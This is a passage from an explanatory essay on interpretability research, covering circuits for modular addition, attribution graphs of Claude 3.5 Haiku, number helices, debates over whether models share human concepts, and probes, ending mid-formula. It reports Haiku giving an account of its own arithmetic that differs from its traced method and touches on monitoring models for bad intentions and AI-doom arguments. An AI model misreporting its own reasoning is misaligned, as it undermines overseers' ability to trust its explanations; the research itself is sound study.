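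The ablations are the most convincing evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network noticeably worse. When the researchers kept those five and removed everything their account left unexplained from the scores, the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, fell by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network perform worse than giving every answer the same probability.

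Knowing the circuit also helped explain grokking, a delayed jump in performance during training. The network memorised its training problems early on but failed at the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test score rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the circuit had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400, well before the test score improved. This was not a forecast, because they learned which frequencies to track from the finished network.

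### Other algorithms for the same sum

Another network can learn a different method from the same problems. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the clock. Networks whose attention pattern could not vary with the input used another, called the pizza. The clock has to multiply numbers derived from *a* by numbers derived from *b*, which is much easier when attention can vary with the input.

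The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.75), on a line through the centre that runs from 60° to 240°. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, with a pair of thin, opposite slices around it, so the network only needs to work out which pair contains the midpoint.

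This fails when two numbers sit directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The formula for the score reflects the weakness:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/P)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

The extra factor at the front of the pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore be less confident about some sums than others, depending on the difference between the numbers, and researchers can check this from its outputs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. One circle gave only 32.8% accuracy, but three together gave 91.4%, because using several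 circles compensates for the sums that a single circle handles poorly.

The researchers could make a network switch quite sharply between the two methods by changing its width or the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel.

It is debatable whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one scheme, a loose form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. Only 10, in that range, leaves remainders of 3 and 10. In this account, the neurons at each frequency respond to a rough set of candidate answers, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. *On the geometry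 and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It analyzes hundreds of circuits and claims that networks with fixed attention and networks with varying attention implement the same algorithm.

The shared scheme helps explain what networks tend to learn when trained on addition. The pizza formula is more useful for auditing a particular network, because it predicts which sums that network will be unsure about.

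*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number does so by addition on a clock. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier Fourier analysis had shown waves of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes this result to the way the analysis ordered the numbers. Once they are sorted by exponent, the network's activity reduces to a few clean frequencies.

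### Building an attribution graph

A language model can do far more than add, and nobody knows in advance which of its parts handle a given sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for tracing a model's computations. The method builds an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

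They begin by training a stand-in for the model's MLPs, because most neurons are polysemantic and make poor building blocks. The stand-in is a second network called a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, another tool for splitting activations into features. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the transcoder to copy the MLPs' outputs while keeping few features active:

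training penalty = (MLP output − copy)² + a charge for active features

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on a typical token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Errors in one layer also affect the next, so they can build up.

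To study one particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They run the original model, measure how far the transcoder's output is from the real one at each layer and token, and add the difference back in as an error term:

MLP output = contributions of the active features + error term

The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed however little the features explain, because the error terms make up any shortfall. An error term is a list of numbers with no label and no record of what produced it.

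Fixing the attention has another benefit, which is that the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. All such contributions add up to the later feature's total input, so a researcher can see how much came from each earlier feature, the words of the prompt, and the error terms.

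Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes, and discards the weakest. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then name each remaining feature by looking at texts in which it is active, and group features that play the same role.

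The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by steering the original model: they set a group of features to the negative of its normal value and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To study two-digit addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, instead of guessing at features from sample texts. Diagonal stripes mean the feature depends on the total, while a regular grid means it depends on last digits.

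*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main paths that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Haiku answers 95.

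The middle step of each path is a kind of lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network like this needs one. A feature's input is the sum of contributions from the two numbers being added, and the feature becomes active when that sum is high enough. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four numbers. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore activate the feature too, although neither equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model has to recognise particular combinations first.

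Steering mostly confirmed the graph. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is much stronger, because reversing the size features also left the last-digit path unchanged.

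Haiku also uses these parts in text that isn't about arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the publication year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This change matches the addition table even though there is no mention of addition in the text, which is good evidence that the feature's label is right.

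The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer prompt and found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, because the model does look up 6 + 9. But in the graph, the tens digit comes from the estimate of the total, not from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but learns to add through whatever weight changes produce right answers. Its explanation can therefore differ from the method it uses, and nothing here suggests that Haiku was hiding how it added.

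### Numbers on a helix

Another group approached the problem by asking how models represent numbers in the first place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each number's activations fit a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A straight-line part grows with the number, while circular parts go round and round:

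helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

*C* is a grid of weights that places these nine quantities in the model's activations. The circle with a period *T* of 10 returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit. The circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for one of the numbers with those for a number from another sum. For example, in 20 + 5, the activations for 20 might be replaced with those for 31. If the replacement contains the information needed for the sum, the score for 36 should rise. With the real activations, the score for the new answer rose by 8.34. With the nine-part helix, it rose by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers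 in a random order had no such effect.

They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. This looks very much like the clock method from the tiny network. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to combine the helices, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

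The helix and the Claude graph are compatible. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same scheme, in which a circle of period 10 corresponds to the last-digit path. But some of Haiku's features don't fit the waves, including one for answers that begin with a 9. Researchers can miss such features if they start from the shape of the activations, or miss the shape that connects the features if they start from each one separately.

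Later work suggests that the details vary a great deal. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B works out months, days and hours in two steps. To find the month six months after August, it would first add 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The tiny network for clock arithmetic does the whole calculation in one step. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that models can have number representations that look similar but differ in their underlying structure. In models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether the waves appear.

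Models do something like carrying in longer sums, where they write the answer piece by piece. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses probes to look for a carry signal in the activations behind each digit. Assuming the model adds the digits themselves correctly, it treats a digit that is one too low as a sign of a lost carry, and a digit that is one too high as a sign of an imaginary carry. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account in which noise pushes the carry signal across a boundary between digits, which would explain why mistakes in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one. This is a little closer to the method Haiku described, although the carrying that children learn does not use a signal that noise can change.

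### What the graphs leave out

Two-digit addition is close to the best case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so that figure is at best a rough guide to how often the method works. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

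Error terms are one reason tracing can fail. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for malicious software, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was very different from its usual input. A concept that people don't have could be hidden in the error terms in the same way. But a large error term isn't evidence of an alien concept, because a transcoder that is too small will leave out ordinary concepts too.

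Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. In one test, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly picked option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following the letter B. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

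The replacement can also compute the right numbers in a different way from the original. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with every further layer. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a short one.

People also mislabel features. Before plotting all 10,000 sums, Ameisen and colleagues thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because of the numbers that tended to follow it in sample texts. They wonder how much worse their labels must be for dozens of slightly different features connected with refusing a request, where there is no complete list of cases to check against.

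Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that this analysis takes a few hours of work for a prompt of only tens of words, and a chain of thought can be a hundred times as long.

### Simpler networks and automatic labels

One response is to build models that are easier to analyze. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. It then cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task.

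One task was to finish a string of text in Python, a programming language in which a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit needs only two MLP neurons and part of one attention head. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head then finds the opening mark, ignores the text after it, and copies the mark's type to the end. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. Even single positions in the residual stream have a clear meaning in this circuit.

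At a given size, a model with more zero weights is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI says that its sparse models are far smaller than leading models, inefficient to train and still largely uninterpreted. The approach also can't yet explain a model already trained in the usual way, though OpenAI hopes eventually to extract sparse circuits from such models.

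Labelling the attribution graphs of ordinary models has become much cheaper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe features and sort them into groups. A researcher needs one or two hours to label a full graph by hand. Their program costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a denser one.

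The researchers tried the program on 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The program found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made the answer more likely, so the groups affected the answer and didn't just have plausible names. But the researchers already knew what to look for in these questions. When they labelled 1,000 graphs of ordinary Wikipedia sentences and had another model pick the ten most promising, they judged two of the ten interesting. In one, features for rivers were active while the model completed a sentence about a highway that follows the "North", before any mention of water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

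Researchers may not need the transcoder. *ADAG* (2026), which also automates the description of graphs, cites evidence that circuits made of raw MLP neurons can be about as compact as circuits made of learned features. Using raw neurons would also avoid the transcoder's copying errors, which could hide part of the computation. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat raw neurons on all their measures, including interpretability.

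For now, automatic labelling works best where a rough label is enough. When Patel and colleagues ran their program on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that people had already found by hand.

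## Whether models use the concepts people use

The tiny network that adds numbers by turning them into angles uses only ordinary trigonometry, but schools don't teach addition that way, so it is hard to say whether the network thinks like a person. Pachocki titled an essay about monitoring OpenAI's models *An Alien Mind*, and the word "alien" is common in debates about AI. The word can refer to the concepts a model uses, the steps it takes or the way it organizes information, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

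### Concepts, procedures and organisation

A model uses different concepts from people if some of its features don't match any idea people have. It uses different procedures if it combines features through steps people don't take. It organises its knowledge differently if, for instance, it keeps two versions of a fact that a person would store once.

Any of these can be true on its own. The network that adds angles follows an unfamiliar procedure with familiar concepts. Another program might follow a familiar procedure with an unfamiliar concept. It could decide whether a patient needs a biopsy as many doctors do, by adding up points and comparing the total with a threshold, but give some of the points for a texture in the scan that no radiologist can see. Organisation can also differ on its own, as it might in a company whose sales and billing departments keep separate address books. The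 addresses are ordinary and both departments look them up in the usual way, but correcting an address in one book leaves it wrong in the other.

If a model's concepts are unfamiliar, no human label will fit them exactly. If only its procedure is unfamiliar, a researcher can label every concept correctly, and the obvious explanation of how they work together can still be wrong, as Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 partly was. If its organisation is unfamiliar, a researcher can be right about the part of the model they examined and wrong about what the model will do elsewhere.

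### Two ways to handle a yellow banana

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a small example of unfamiliar organisation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended Anthropic's attribution graphs to cover attention patterns, which earlier graphs had held fixed. They asked the model to answer yes or no to the statement that the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", then "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red".

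The researchers expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads looked from the colour word back to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. An attention head's score for a pair of positions breaks down into contributions from pairs of features:

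contribution = activation of the colour feature × weight for the pair × activation of the banana feature

The matching heads contributed positively for yellow with banana and negatively for red with banana, while the clashing heads did the reverse. When the researchers turned down a "yellow" feature and turned up a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer flipped to "No". Flipping a "No" to a "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because several checks have to succeed before the model accepts a statement.

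The same heads seem to check sums. Given "18+5=23?", they responded to a feature for numbers five apart, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model had first computed the answer.

Haiku may use one mechanism to produce the word "yellow" and another to judge whether bananas are yellow. If a person said that bananas were yellow and then denied it, we would suspect confusion or a lie, but a model might contradict itself this way because the two mechanisms produced conflicting results.

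Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and they point out that people take similar shortcuts. A person can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without multiplying. Haiku's organisation may therefore be closer to how people reason than to the textbook picture of reasoning.

### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a much bolder claim in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He describes an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and not made from our concepts. In his view, even if we could understand what the numbers inside a model represent, we would find very little that translates into human thinking.

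Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that text captures only the surface of human thought, so a model trained on it can't copy what lies underneath. If the model becomes good enough at predicting people, he argues, it will do so by working out what they will write, which is different from thinking as they do.

Yudkowsky's example was GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose computations nobody could read in any detail. Researchers have since found features in language models for Texas and for numbers ending in 6, both familiar concepts. That counts against the strongest form of the claim. But these are features that people managed to name, and Anthropic's graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On the other prompts, the model could have used alien concepts, or ordinary ones that the tools failed to pick out.

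The best experimental evidence for concepts that people lack comes from image classifiers. Researchers had long been able to change a classifier's answer by altering a photo too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues disputed the common view that this was a malfunction. They built a training set by choosing a new label at random for each photo, then altering the photo until a classifier gave it that label. A photo of a dog might be filed under "cat", for example, so to a person the set looked mislabelled.

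Then they trained a new classifier on that set and tested it on ordinary photos with the correct labels. It got about 63% right on a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. The visible contents of the training photos had nothing to do with the labels, so the classifier must have learned from the invisible alterations. Those alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

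This is close to the imaginary biopsy program. A network found patterns that are real and useful but invisible to us, and used them for an ordinary task, sorting pictures. It's less clear how much language models rely on similar patterns. A person can see every character of a prompt, but nobody would notice a faint statistical pattern spread over thousands of words.

### The case for shared concepts

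The main opposing idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds will tend to settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effects on anything outside the tank depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any system that has to predict those effects would benefit from learning those quantities.

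John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about this hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right about it at about 10% to 20%. Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis fails badly, a human concept translated into an AI's terms might be too long to fit inside the AI. Interpretability would then yield weak correlations that break down in new situations, however good the tools became.

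In the first reply to Wentworth's essay, a commenter defends a more moderate version of the alien-concepts view. The commenter predicts that an AI might well have distinct thoughts about electrons, but that its concepts will differ more from people's when they concern possible actions, and most when they depend on the AI's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example of the last kind. A system without anything like effort might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them.

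MIRI accepts that any learner is pushed towards an accurate picture of its environment as reality corrects its wrong predictions. Two accurate pictures can still use different concepts, but both sides can accept that an AI could share much of our physics. The important disagreement is about concepts such as human values, which MIRI considers heavily dependent on what humans are like inside. Somebody checking a model for bad intentions would most want to find these concepts.

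Training on human text is a separate reason to expect models to use people's concepts. A model that predicts what people write has to keep track of what they find fair, easy or upsetting, whether or not it has any use for those ideas itself. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that any efficient model of human behaviour will include human values as fairly explicit variables.

Another commenter compares an AI to an actor, who can play a serial killer convincingly without feeling the urge to kill. The analogy illustrates the limits of the argument from text well. A feature for kindness, or one of the emotion directions that researchers have found in Claude, shows that the model can represent the concept, but the model might use it only to predict people's behaviour and decide what to do on some other basis.

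### Measuring whether models agree

If the world does favour certain concepts, models trained separately should come to resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

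Researchers can't test this by comparing activations number by number. The seventeenth number in one model has no connection to the seventeenth in another, and the lists may have different lengths. They compare relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues mostly used a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

overlap = inputs that are among the k nearest in both models ÷ k

For example, when k is 2, the two pictures nearest to a photo of a red car in a vision model might show a second red car and a fire engine. The two captions nearest to the photo's caption in a language model might describe that second red car and a racetrack. One of the two neighbours matches, so the overlap is 0.5. The final score is the average overlap across all inputs. Because each picture has a caption, the measure can compare a model trained only on images with one trained only on text.

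Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wider range of tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. They scored agreement by taking each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs and measuring the share that two models had in common. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, though chance would give about 0.01. The paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

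"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models' representations would converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Consider a model that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, and under mild conditions, its representations satisfy

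dot product of a and b = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their dot product is log 4 (about 1.39) plus the constant. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so the vision model and the language model have the same dot products, up to a constant.

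Real pictures and sentences don't match up this neatly. Huh and colleagues note that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. Their proof also covers only certain kinds of training.

Even if this hypothesis is true, models may not use human concepts, because their representations could match each other's without matching people's. In language models, though, the distances between colours resemble the distances people perceive, and Huh and colleagues got roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in photos. They also cite similarities between networks and brains, but acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, so models could be converging on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

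### How much of the agreement survives

Several studies in 2026 reexamined these results. Much of the argument concerns another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once. For each model, researchers make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs and subtract the averages. They then treat each table as one long arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

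CKA = dot product of the tables ÷ (length of table A × length of table B)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide networks can get high CKA scores without having anything in common. Two networks whose activations were pure noise, with *d* numbers for each of *n* inputs, would score roughly *d* ÷ (*d* + *n*), because every input is similar to itself in both tables. That is 0.5 when *d* equals *n*. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison between pictures and captions, *d* ranged from about a fifth of *n* to eight times *n*.

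These comparisons also unfairly favor deep networks, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right pictures, then recalculated the score many times. They set the new zero point at *τ*, a level that shuffled data reaches only about 5% of the time:

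corrected score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative

When *τ* is 0.4, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place inputs. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

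Even the overlap in nearest neighbours between vision and language models may be weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that among 1,024 pictures, two models can have the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Increasing the collection to 15 million reduced the overlap for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many pictures, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between models with the same kind of input held up under similar increases, so agreement is still possible in a larger collection. Richer captions and stronger language models did not produce agreement on the details either.

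Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer comparison than ten out of 1,024, so some of the fall is expected. They also found that correcting for chance matches can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. They consider convergence on the overall layout an open question.

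*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also tries to defend the larger claim, by separating the pattern of connections between inputs from the distances between them. It looks for agreement in the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs, which is a property of the whole collection. But when Shi and colleagues examined the links that vision and language models shared, about 88% joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeated the local result.

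The evidence that models use the concepts people use is quite good for broad categories but poor for fine distinctions. Broad agreement may be enough to label a feature "cars", but it would be much less reassuring to someone who needs to know exactly how a model distinguishes persuading a user from manipulating one.

Models with similar representations don't necessarily use the same procedures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that they agreed mostly in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and agreed most on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights scored higher for similarity on CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and the paper concludes that learning makes models less alike. I would trust that conclusion less if the random networks were only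 passing on similarities already present in the input, but the comparison does show that a high score need not come from learning.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similarity scores are correlations and may not reflect representation at all. It recommends studying how models use the shared structure when they perform a task. Researchers have also hardly begun to test the hypothesis on models that predict how an environment will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether training for consistent predictions pushes such models towards a shared structure.

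### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct comparison with people because players have names for many of the ideas they use, and experts can mark positions that illustrate them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned chess only by playing against itself, with no human games or writing to learn from. Any human concepts inside it must therefore have come from the game.

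In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues detected human chess concepts even in AlphaZero's late layers. This is good evidence for natural abstraction, at least in a small world with fixed rules. They then looked for concepts that human players don't have.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers recorded its activations along a preferred line, *z*⁺, and along a worse one, *z*⁻. They then searched for a direction *v* that used as few of the numbers as possible and gave the preferred line a higher reading:

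v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

For example, if the activations were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2), the direction (1, 0, 0) would distinguish them, with readings of 3 and 1. A direction that does this across many positions may represent an idea that guides AlphaZero's choices.

A candidate concept may also be an accident. The later version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. The researchers therefore tested whether each candidate could be taught. They trained a weaker network on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same type. They also discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain.

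Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied the continuations AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

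The study had only four players and no comparison group that took the puzzles without the lesson, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement. But these players had little left to learn about ordinary chess, so the result is more interesting than the same gain would be among beginners.

### A chess engine that seems to drift away

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for another engine, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to detect six human concepts in the model, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers, the probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, they were typically right 50% to 65%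 of the time, not far above guessing. The researchers describe the later layers as drifting towards alien representations.

They also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are no help. Experts labelled 240 positions for the test. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, but in the detailed results, probes trained on standard chess lost about 1 to 12 percentage points. The smallest loss was for control of the centre and the largest for knight outposts. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the engine relies on memorised patterns, but the probes might also have done worse because they were trained on a different kind of position.

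The fading of human concepts also has a more ordinary explanation. Early layers are close to the description of the board, so a probe may work out from the position that a knight has an outpost, whether or not the engine uses that fact. Late layers are close to the choice of move, and by then the engine may have used the concept and dropped it. The study measured what probes could detect and did not remove the concepts to see whether the engine played worse.

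The most flexible of the three types of probe did worst, even though it had access to all the activations in a layer and should in principle have found at least as much as the others. Its poor results suggest that the probes had too few training examples, and that some failures to find a concept were due to the probe rather than the concept's absence from the model.

The results for AlphaZero's late layers are different, but the two engines also differ in design and training. One possible reason for the different results is that AlphaZero has to evaluate the whole position as well as choose a move, so it may need to keep information that the other engine can discard.

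### Concepts that nobody can learn

The grandmasters saw only a tiny part of what the search in AlphaZero found, because the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts before any person looked at them. The study shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. It can't show what share they could learn, since the researchers selected for concepts that were easy to teach.

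The test doesn't show that the other 976 are alien. Many were probably accidental directions that contained nothing to learn. Others may have been real concepts that the weaker network failed to learn because it needed more examples or lacked other concepts they depended on. The test can't distinguish these cases. It also used a network as the student, and what is easy for a network to learn may be impossible for a person.

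A grandmaster's success on the puzzles is also ambiguous. A grandmaster who chooses AlphaZero's move may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or may have found a rough human substitute that works on the puzzles but fails in more unusual positions. Telling which would require puzzles where the concept and the substitute lead to different moves, and those are hard to design without already understanding the concept.

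Researchers could still learn something about a concept that nobody can grasp. They can ablate a direction or steer the model with it without knowing what it means, and record when it is active and which moves follow. If the results were consistent, they could use the direction to predict some of AlphaZero's play, even if they could never explain the concept to a chess player.

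## Probes for concepts already in mind

Lomasov and colleagues could search a chess engine for knight outposts because players already had a name for them. Every ordinary probe also depends on a concept somebody already has. Its makers choose the concept, collect examples with and without it, run them through the model, and fit a simple classifier to the activations. The probe needs only one multiplication for each number in an activation, so it is practical to run it on every token the model reads or writes.

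### From labelled examples to a threshold

The simplest recipe averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Dividing *v* by its length |*v*| gives a direction. The score of a new activation *h* is its dot product with that direction:

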